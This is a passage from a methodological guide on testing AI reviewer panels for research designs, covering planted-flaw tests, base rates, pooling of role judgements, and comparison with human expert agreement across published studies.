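3. Ask an expert who didn't write the edit to confirm that it makes the study worse and that a reader can tell this from the design alone.
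4. Write down what a review must mention to count as a hit.
5. Run the panel on all 80 texts in random order, each in a new session, with its usual prompts and no hint about planted flaws.
6. Have someone check both reviews of each pair against the hit criterion without knowing which review belongs to the flawed copy.

Experts should check planted flaws because a change in method doesn't always make a design worse. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, with one planted flaw per pair. The designs were about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed only 2% of the text. After several automatic checks, people with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample of the pairs. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this review that 86% of the pairs are valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that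 the method had changed but not that it had clearly become worse.

A review should count as a hit only if it diagnoses the planted flaw. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) analyses 1,445 reviews of 31 papers in which a figure contradicts the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed the contradiction in 15.3% of its reviews. Five other models diagnosed it in only 0.83% of their reviews, although they mentioned the flawed element in 55.4%. For the confounded reminder study, a review that said "the Tuesday and Friday classes need more description" would only mention the flawed element. To count as a hit, it would have to say that the day of the class could explain the difference in attendance.

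Testing a panel on forty flawed designs gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If it catches 16 of them, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 55%. With ten designs per kind of flaw, only large differences between kinds can be detected.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of flawed designs in which the panel catches the flaw. Specificity is the share of sound designs that it leaves alone:

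$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{flawed designs caught}}{\text{all flawed designs}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{sound designs left alone}}{\text{all sound designs}}$$

A user of the panel also wants to know how many of its alarms are right. This depends on the share of designs that are flawed, π. With *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity,

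$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the methodologist catches 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound designs. Among 100 designs, 30 of them flawed, it raises 12 correct alarms and 14 false ones, so 46% of its alarms (12 of 26) are correct. In the test, where half the designs are flawed, the figure would be 67%. Testers therefore have to recalculate this figure using the share of flawed designs that the panel will meet in practice.

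Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these results. The methodologist judges 68 of the 100 designs correctly, but passing every design would get 70 right. Huang and Zhou found much the same with real conference decisions. At the actual acceptance rate, their automated verdicts were no more accurate than rejecting every paper, except in one case where they were 0.3 percentage points better.

Untouched copies can also contain flaws that nobody planted. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran twelve review systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, with and without planted errors. Their own system, Skepthical, raised 106 objections to the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, but only 2.8% were clearly false. Counting every objection to an untouched paper as a false alarm would therefore have been badly misleading.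 It is better to count only objections that the panel says must be resolved before the study goes ahead, and to have an expert check each one. Reliability also varies by type of objection. Across the leading models, 3% of general objections were false, compared with 30% of the mathematical ones in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Stock criticism causes the opposite problem, because it can match a planted flaw by luck. Suppose the methodologist flags the sample as possibly too small in 70% of the designs with a planted sample-size flaw and in 55% of their untouched versions. Then only 15 percentage points of its detection rate are a response to the flaw. Step 6 exposes this by checking the same criterion on both copies.

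### Pooling the objections of four roles

Now suppose that four roles each catch 40% of flaws and wrongly flag 20% of sound designs, and that their errors are independent. If an alarm from any role counts, the panel misses a flaw only when all four miss it:

$$s = 1 - 0.60^4 = 0.87 \qquad f = 1 - 0.80^4 = 0.59$$

The panel catches more than twice as many flaws as a single role does, but it also flags nearly three times as many sound designs. If 30% of designs are flawed, 39% of the panel's flags are correct, compared with 46% for the single role.

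Roles that run on the same model probably make overlapping judgements. A simple model of this overlap assumes that all four roles give the same answer on half of the designs and answer independently on the rest, so any two roles have a correlation of 0.5. The table also shows the results of requiring at least two roles to flag a design.

| Rule | Flaws caught | Sound designs flagged | Alarms that are right | Still flawed among designs without an alarm |
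|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| Any of four, independent | 87% | 59% | 39% | 12% |
| Any of four, correlation 0.5 | 64% | 40% | 41% | 21% |
| Any of four, identical | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| Two of four, independent | 52% | 18% | 55% | 20% |
| Two of four, correlation 0.5 | 46% | 19% | 51% | 22% |

Correlation between the roles' judgements removes much of the benefit of pooling them. It also means that 21% of the designs that pass without an alarm are still flawed, compared with 12% when the roles are independent. The worst case is a panel whose roles tend to catch the same flaws but raise false alarms on different designs. It would catch 64% of flaws and flag 59% of sound designs, and only 32% of its alarms would be right. Researchers should therefore measure the overlap between roles' alarms separately for flawed and untouched designs.

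In every column, requiring two alarms looks better than relying on one role, but the calculation assumes that every role can catch every flaw, which isn't true when roles have separate checklists.

Real systems miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, but their misses don't overlap completely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, yet they all missed the same seven. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Four roles on one model may do better than repeated runs because their prompts differ, but Litvak's result is a good reason to include at least two models.

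### What models find and miss

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced LimitGen, an early test of this kind. The team used GPT-4o to create 1,000 flawed examples from 500 papers on language processing, and human experts checked them. Some edits removed an important comparison or replaced a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. The reviewers knew which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design, which made the task easier than an open review. GPT-4o named the right kind of limitation in 52% of the examples, and humans in 86%.

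A multi-agent system modelled on MARG and using the smaller GPT-4o mini caught 68% of the planted limitations, compared with 49% for GPT-4o mini alone. But the system also made more comments, and they were often vague. It averaged 1.83 out of 5 for how closely its comments matched the planted limitation, while humans averaged 3.52. Giving the reviewers related papers raised GPT-4o's rate to 64% and the multi-agent system's to 78%, probably because a missing comparison is easier to notice after seeing what similar studies compare.

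Models have improved since then, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because later tests use different errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The instructions mattered most for weaker reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt simply asked for a referee report and 37% with the detailed instructions. This supports giving each role a checklist, although the planted errors were mostly inconsistencies and wrong numbers, equations and citations. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments, which are the main concern in a design.

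#### Inserted contradictions

Models also catch a flaw more often when it affects a paper's main claim. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model map 257 AI conference papers as networks of claims, evidence and methods. They then inserted 1,164 logical contradictions into copies of the papers, one per copy. A contradiction had distance 0 if it was in a main claim, 1 if it was in a point directly linked to a main claim, and so on. Each system wrote about four reviews per paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if at least one review correctly identified it.

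Their own system, which reads the paper three times before writing its review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. Its detection rate generally fell as distance increased. Part of its lead came from the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, because an older review method also improved considerably when run on it. They used another model, o3, to score detections. In a check, o3 recognised 86.8% of correct detections, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

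The same system did much worse on real errors. For papers that their authors had withdrawn, its reviews raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases and matched it exactly in 16%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the stated reasons were vague and most of these papers were in mathematics and physics. But planted contradictions may also be easier to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

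Other evidence also suggests that good results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on cancer research papers. The models found only one of 13 contradictions that a human had identified, though GPT-5 found five that the human had missed. A design panel should therefore also review old designs whose flaws came to light only when someone ran the study.

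#### Omissions, overclaims and causal direction

Simulated reviewers are particularly weak at noticing missing information. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about advance registration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. A design panel may also miss the omission if the reminder study doesn't mention students who leave.

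Models also miss claims that go beyond the evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test with 717 known issues in 200 papers. The average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the overclaims in the prose. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer that caught 27% of the reasoning errors planted in 115 papers. The errors it missed included inconsistent numbers and mistakes about the direction of cause and effect. It had noted some of the missed errors while reading but left them out of the final review, so a panel's program should save the agents' working notes as well as the chair's summary.

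### Flaws in experiment designs

The *Tampered ML* pairs are the closest published evidence on designs, since the texts contain no results. The flaws include confounded comparisons, measures that don't match the claim, and circular evaluations. Models saw the sound and flawed versions side by side and chose the sounder one, then did so again with the order reversed. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

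A panel usually sees one design at a time, which is harder than comparing two versions. When the models scored each version separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. No model did better, and more detailed scoring guides didn't close the gap. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models found easy, and some of the remaining pairs are invalid, so accuracy on ordinary flaws may be higher. But real designs may have several interacting weaknesses, and there is no corrected copy for comparison.

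The models often named the planted flaw but gave it too little weight. They also favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, more open about their procedures or more conventional. In the reminder study, a rule to "exclude participants in the reminder group who open fewer than three messages" undoes the random assignment, because it removes the least engaged students from only one group. A panel could still prefer this version to one without an exclusion rule, because the rule sounds careful.

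Telling the models that one design contained a flaw improved their choices, and naming the kind of flaw improved them further. This suggests asking the methodologist to look for one kind of flaw at a time. The researcher should then measure false alarms again, because a prompt that assumes a flaw may also produce objections to sound designs.

### Published articles as a standard of soundness

Some studies treat published articles as sound to avoid the work of collecting sound designs. In Hamroun's study, four models wrote 800 reviews of 200 articles from leading journals, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. The detection rate for one planted flaw ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across the models. Models can therefore give mostly negative verdicts and still miss a specific error. One model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so it would do the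 same for every flawed article whether or not it noticed the flaw. A negative verdict alone therefore shouldn't count as detecting the flaw.

Treating 75.6% as a false-alarm rate assumes that all 200 articles were sound and that a sound article deserves at most minor changes. Either assumption could be wrong. Journals often request major revisions of papers they later publish, and they select for importance as well as soundness. Peer review also misses many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises earlier trials, including one in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten planted major errors and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified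 an inserted flaw.

The absence of a retraction doesn't show that a paper is sound either. Journals had retracted only about 0.2% of papers in 2022, while many published findings fail to replicate. An AI agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational-physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly 40% of them.

Still, the four models read the same articles, so their rates of negative verdicts must differ so widely largely because some models are stricter than others. Hamroun's figures don't show how many of the criticisms were wrong. Comparing each article with a copy that contains a planted flaw is fairer, because both versions have the same hidden defects, if any.

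### Using objections without trusting the score

A panel can write a useful list of objections even if its score is uninformative. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers to contradict the rest of the text. Reviewers running on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 quoted the wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, but lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. Quoting a number doesn't prove the reviewer noticed the error. But when Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, the average score still fell by less than 10 points with each model.

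Pooling the roles' alarms is also better suited to listing objections than to rejecting designs. With four independent roles and 100 designs, the panel flags 67 designs, of which 26 are flawed and 41 are sound. If the researcher rejects every flagged design, they lose 41 of the 70 sound ones. If they check each objection instead, they spend some time on those 41 and keep them. Someone who wants to improve a single design can therefore accept far more false alarms than someone who needs an automatic filter.

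The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some may have identified real problems that Litvak hadn't planted, but checking them all at five minutes each would take more than four hours per paper. The number of comments is a poor measure of quality, since the same model with less reasoning made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) measures serious omissions separately from serious criticisms that the reviewer should withdraw or narrow.

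Checking the most serious objections first would save time, but the panel's own labels may not identify them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models reviewing other models' work, found that the severity label was a weak guide to what to check first. Of the false alarms from reviewers running on a different model, 9.4% reflected the reviewer's training data, usually because the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. For designs, it may be better to start with objections that cite a specific line and explain how it could change the result. A researcher can check an objection such as "Tuesday classes get reminders and Friday classes don't" against the plan in seconds.

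Checking the panel's objections does not reveal the flaws it missed. A structured form can help catch omissions because a program can detect an empty field for dropouts or exclusions without relying on a model.

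## Comparing the panel's ratings with those of human experts

Unlike a planted flaw, a rating such as the reminder study's 5.75 has no known correct answer to check it against. Until someone runs the study, the best available standard is usually the judgement of experts in the field, who often disagree. A panel's agreement with experts therefore means little unless the researcher also knows how well the experts agree with one another (the human baseline).

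### How far experts agree with one another

In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. According to Kim and colleagues, each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, that means they both accept 12 or 13 and disagree on about 25, compared with 37 or 38 if they chose at random. Kappa is then about 0.33.

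Grant panels seem to be no more consistent. *Silicon Reviewers* (Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj) reports that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do, because a committee averages out some of its members' differences. *Silicon Reviewers* puts agreement between reviewers at a kappa of about 0.17, and *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites the same value from a meta-analysis of 48 studies.

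Agreement on research ideas judged without results varies widely. In *InsightPro*, three experts scored AI-generated ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists chose the better of two AI-generated ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort published management articles into four quality tiers based only on their research questions and theoretical framing.

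| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas in AI research | Correlation 0.57 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of ideas in computer science | 56.8% agreement, alpha 0.61 |
| Baig and colleagues | AI safety proposals | Same preference in 53% of pairs |
| Gong and colleagues | 120 management research questions | Kappa 0.05, alpha 0.31 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can count close ratings as partial agreement. This makes a large difference for the management editors. They rarely chose the same tier, and one often rated a question "good" when another rated it "top", but they agreed somewhat on which questions were better.

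Expert agreement varies between studies partly because the items differ. Experts agree more easily on a mixture of strong and weak ideas than on ideas of similar quality, just as a panel looks more repeatable on a varied set of designs. Six systems produced the ideas in *InsightPro*, whereas a single system wrote the AI safety proposals. A baseline from another study is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the designs the panel will judge.

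### The ceiling on observed agreement

The question-only test needed a correction because noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. The same formula, turned round, gives the correlation to expect between the panel and the experts. Suppose every score is the sum of a stable part and an error, and the panel's errors have nothing to do with the experts' errors. The errors then add to the variance of each set of scores but not to the covariance between the two sets. With *R* for reliability, as before,

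$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{panel}} \times R_{\text{experts}}}$$

The correlation between the stable parts can't exceed 1, so the expected value of the observed correlation can't exceed the square root. In the earlier example, the panel's five-run average had a reliability of 0.77. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.50} = 0.62$$

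In this test, a panel that matched the experts' shared judgement perfectly would still correlate with their ratings at only about 0.62. An observed correlation of 0.45 is therefore stronger than it looks, because it implies that the stable parts of the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.45/0.62, or about 0.73.

Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average, as it did for repeated runs:

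| Experts averaged | Reliability of their average | Ceiling with one run of the panel (0.40) | Ceiling with five runs (0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

With only one expert, no number of runs can raise the ceiling above 0.71. Recruiting two more experts raises it more than extra runs can, but costs far more.

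Even if a panel agrees with experts more closely than they agree with one another, it isn't necessarily the better judge. The same caution applies to the popular claim that a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. Two experts whose ratings each have a reliability of 0.50 correlate at 0.50 on average. By the same arithmetic as above, a five-run panel can correlate with one of them at up to 0.62, because averaging removes much of the panel's noise. This may explain part of Guo's result, in which Opus 5.5's percentiles followed the average of two reviewers more closely than a third reviewer's rating did.

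The formula also assumes that the panel's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If they are related, observed agreement can be too high. For example, if both the panel and the experts give higher scores to longer proposals, that shared preference counts as agreement. Chen and colleagues checked for this preference using pairs of ideas from systems of similar strength, and found a small one in both experts and model judges. Experts chose the longer idea 52.8% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the criterion, and model judges chose it 50.9% to 62.0% of the time.

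The two reliabilities also differ in whether lasting preferences count as noise. They do in the experts' 0.50, which comes from comparing different people. An expert could repeat her own scores almost perfectly and still disagree with her colleagues because she cares more about theory than they do. The panel's 0.77 comes from running the same model repeatedly, so a preference that the model holds in every run doesn't lower it.

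### Running the comparison

A comparison on designs could go as follows:

1. Collect about 60 designs of the kind the panel will judge, since the twenty from the repeatability test give only a rough correlation. With 60, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.67.
2. Find at least three experts for each design. Hide the authors' names, any use of AI in the drafting, and the panel's scores.
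3. Give the experts and the agents the same text, criteria, anchors and scale, and the same access to related literature.
4. Have each expert score the designs alone and in random order. Keep these scores even if the experts later discuss them.
5. Run the panel five times and average its scores.
6. Leave out one expert at a time. Correlate that expert's scores with the average of the remaining experts, do the same for the panel's scores, and report both figures.

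The last step is a fair test because the panel and the omitted expert are compared with the same target. The panel still has the advantage of averaging, so the result for a single run is also worth reporting.

The set of plans should include some written by people and some by models if the panel will review both. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues built such a set for physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each of eight projects, human researchers and three models independently wrote one-page plans, 32 in all. A researcher can use a set like this to check whether the panel ranks AI-written plans higher than the experts do.

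The main resource this test requires is the experts' time. If three experts spend 20 minutes on each of 60 designs, the test takes 60 hours of their time in total. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each, and such short readings may be one reason their researchers agreed so little at first.

Discussion helped those researchers agree only in some cases. Four of them scored each group of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Across all judgements, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. Among judgements made with strong confidence, it was 59% before and 68% after, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would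 work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct.

Relying on experts' confidence in every field would be risky. In the management study, neither confidence nor career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted which editors were more accurate. Keeping only the confident judgements also makes the test easier than the panel's real work. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement rose to 77%. A panel that does well on such pairs may still be unable to choose among finalists of similar quality.

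Agreement on rankings and agreement on pass/fail decisions need separate figures. Suppose a panel puts ten designs in the same order as the experts but gives each one a higher score. With a pass mark of 6, the experts pass three designs, and the panel passes those and five others. The rank correlation is 1, but the panel and the experts agree on only five of the ten verdicts, and kappa is 0.19. Moving the panel's pass mark would remove all the disagreement in this example, and it also helped with Huang and Zhou's lenient model.

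### Ratings of ideas and proposals

*InsightPro* reports the most encouraging result for ratings. Six systems each produced one idea in each of 12 areas of AI research, and experts scored the 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. They rated contribution, importance, two kinds of novelty, soundness and the quality of the proposal. Averaged over these six criteria, the correlation was 0.57 among the experts and 0.59 between them and GPT-6 Astra. Agreement with the experts rose with the strength of the model, and Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, reached 0.43. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means that the model and an expert would put two randomly chosen ideas in the same order about 70% of the time.

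How good a correlation of 0.59 is depends on which human scores it was calculated against. If it is the average of the model's correlations with each expert, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than another expert would. If it is the correlation with the three experts' average score, another expert of the same quality should reach about 0.67, so the model did worse. The sample is too small to tell whether the model is better or worse than another expert, since on a single criterion a correlation of 0.59 across 72 ideas has a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.72.

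GPT-6 Astra also wrote the ideas that it judged. This probably didn't inflate the correlation much, because a general preference for its own work would raise all the scores alike. The format of the ideas is a greater concern, because each system's ideas kept their own layout, and the experts and the model could both have favoured the systems with the most polished presentation.

Soundness, the criterion with the least agreement, was also the only one on which GPT-6 Astra's ratings matched the experts' less closely than the experts' ratings matched one another. This is a problem for design review, where soundness matters most. Another test in *InsightPro* suggests that soundness scores depend heavily on how detailed a plan is. The system expanded short idea cards into full plans while keeping the core idea fixed. For its multi-agent version, the average soundness score from two model judges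 rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. Scores for contribution changed by at most 0.14 points, and those for importance fell slightly.

Some of that rise may be deserved, since a plan that specifies how students receive reminders can be sounder than one that doesn't. But a panel could also give higher ratings for detail that adds no rigour. When a panel compares designs, their descriptions should all cover the same questions at similar length.

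#### Choosing the better of two ideas

Chen and colleagues tested model judges on a much larger set. Fourteen models and five research agents (each run on two models) received the titles and abstracts that a real paper had cited and proposed new research from them. Experts then saw two anonymous proposals on a topic they knew and chose a winner, a tie or "both bad". This gave over 6,000 votes. Fourteen models later judged the same pairs. Here is how often the best and worst of them agreed with the experts, with half credit for ties:

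| Criterion | Best model | Worst model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 72.6% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Novelty | 68.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| Significance | 65.7% | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Specificity | 69.3% | 58.8% | 51.1% |
| Feasibility | 64.6% | 54.9% | 51.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was best on every criterion except specificity. The models did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. However, the models are about a year old, and noise in the votes limits how well any judge could do.

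The best model's 72.6% and the 56.8% agreement among experts are probably not on the same scale. If experts agreed on only 56.8% of two-way choices, even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single expert's vote at most 68% of the time. The model is unlikely to have done better than that. Scoring an omitted expert's votes in the same way as the model's would give a more useful human baseline.

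The results in *TASTE* (Baig and colleagues) are much less favourable to models. On its 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points for each model, and nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing. The proposals were written by AI and the researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field, so these figures may not hold for human-written proposals or more senior experts.

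In the test, Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It did almost as well (58%) when it rated each proposal separately, which is how most panels work. Reversing the order of a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A panel could make a similar mistake by rewarding a design that fits the call for proposals but can't produce a valid result.

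*TASTE* and *InsightPro* don't necessarily contradict each other. *TASTE* didn't include GPT-6 Astra, and all its proposals came from one system, so they had fewer obvious differences in presentation. AI safety researchers may also weigh considerations that a general model doesn't know about.

#### Social-science questions

The management study comes closest to testing judgements of social-science questions before their results are known. Gong and colleagues took 120 articles published after June 2025 and kept only the research question and theoretical framing. The editors and 11 models then assigned each one to a tier, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the article. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

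| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of these models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of editors | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The majority vote excludes 31 articles on which the editors' votes tied. On the other 89, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 32% to 52%, so the study doesn't show that the editors beat the best model. A group of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers did about as well as the editors, scoring 40.8% by majority vote. Junior researchers might therefore be an affordable source of ratings for some tests, although this test measured only how well people guess a journal's standing.

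The models did not use the whole scale well. Six of the 11 never put an article in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier. Yet when Gong and colleagues asked some of the models to choose the better of two articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 77.3% of 300 pairs and GPT-5.2 on 78.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As in Guo's test of a coarse scale, the models could apparently order the articles better than their ratings showed.

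The trained model's 59.2% may reflect knowledge of journal fashions as well as judgement of quality. Gong and colleagues trained it on 4,479 other research questions labelled with journal tiers, so it learned what leading journals tend to publish. The journals had also judged finished articles, including the quality of their data, which nobody could infer from the question alone. A low score against this standard is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement about questions.

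#### What experts think of AI proposals

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as writers of proposals rather than as judges. The models read literature published up to the end of 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. Eleven experienced reviewers then rated 96 of these proposals and 96 papers published in 2026, without knowing the source of each document. Each document received two reviews. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation, 12 points lower for feasibility and 20 points lower for expected success.

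The gap may partly reflect distrust of AI, since reviewers labelled the work as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of human papers. The human papers also had an advantage because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail completely. But the pattern fits the weak feasibility judgements in *Ideation Arena*. A panel may be better at recognising a well-presented idea than at predicting whether the study will work, so a researcher with limited access to experts should probably ask them about feasibility first.

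### Better written reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report the strongest result in favour of AI reviewers. Their AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they built. However, the study assessed written reviews rather than the accuracy of ratings.

The human reviews came from a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to journals. It selects reviewers carefully, pays them well and asks for comprehensive, constructive comments. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible drafts and their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice in separate sessions, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written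 prompt and web search.

The judge, GPT-5.5, first listed the topics that mattered for each paper, so that a paper without figures wouldn't be judged on its figures, and then compared the two reviews on those topics. It ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of the review. The rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources.

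A model judge may rate text higher if it sounds like a model's. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and they compared the claims in each review with the manuscript. They also asked former editors of major journals to judge a sample of pairs blind. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases. The editors' judgements are particularly valuable because they don't depend on a model's ratings.

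Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study by Rajakumar and colleagues of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. These studies used different models, instructions and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

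In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of papers from *Nature*-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did. Their typical errors included misunderstanding the conventions of a subfield and treating minor problems as serious ones.

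That last weakness shows how a good review can come with a rating far from the experts' average, because identifying problems correctly doesn't determine how much weight each one deserves. Suppose two reviewers of the reminder study both explain clearly that keener students may sign up. One rates the design 3 because the comparison can't answer the question, and the other rates it 7 because the problem is easy to fix. An editor could prefer either review, but only one of the ratings can be close to the experts' average.

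The service told the human reviewers in King and Worthington's study not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal or met a particular standard. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) therefore treats the result as limited evidence that AI can help to improve papers, and argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

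*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference that added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper sent for full review. In 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. But the system had difficulty judging which problems mattered most. Like overpraise, this weakness matters more when choosing among ten designs than when revising one.

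### Role-playing panels and untested fields

*InsightPro*, *Ideation Arena*, *TASTE* and the management study all tested models that judged alone, and a single model wrote each review in King and Worthington's study. People have compared panels with human reviewers mainly on finished papers and mainly on written comments, as in Taechoyotin and Acuna's blind matches. The agreement figures above may therefore not hold for a panel in which a program combines the ratings of a theorist, a methodologist, an editor and a devil's advocate.

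No published study seems to have compared such a panel with experts on social science or biomedical designs that had not yet been carried out. The management study covers a similar subject, but its texts contained no methods, so a methodologist would have had almost nothing to assess. *Just Ask the Model* compares model and human ratings of 60 working papers in economics and the social sciences. GPT-5 Pro agreed with human evaluators on the ranking of overall quality at least as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. This is useful evidence about ratings, but the papers reported completed research and the model worked alone.

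There is even less evidence for the life sciences. *Ideation Arena* includes a small biology pilot in which four experts each made about 50 comparisons and agreed about 54% of the time. In a similar physics pilot, agreement was 56%. Both pilots ranked the systems that wrote the ideas and didn't test models as judges.

In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan for filling this gap, a "grant simulation machine". They would train AI agents on a funder's past evaluations until the agents behaved like its expert panels, and check them against real decisions. The agents could then try out changes that would be expensive or unfair to test on live applications, such as a golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the others don't support, or a partial lottery, which chooses at random among proposals that are good enough. Renganathan and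 colleagues have a partner that can supply both evaluations and later outcomes, but they have no results yet.

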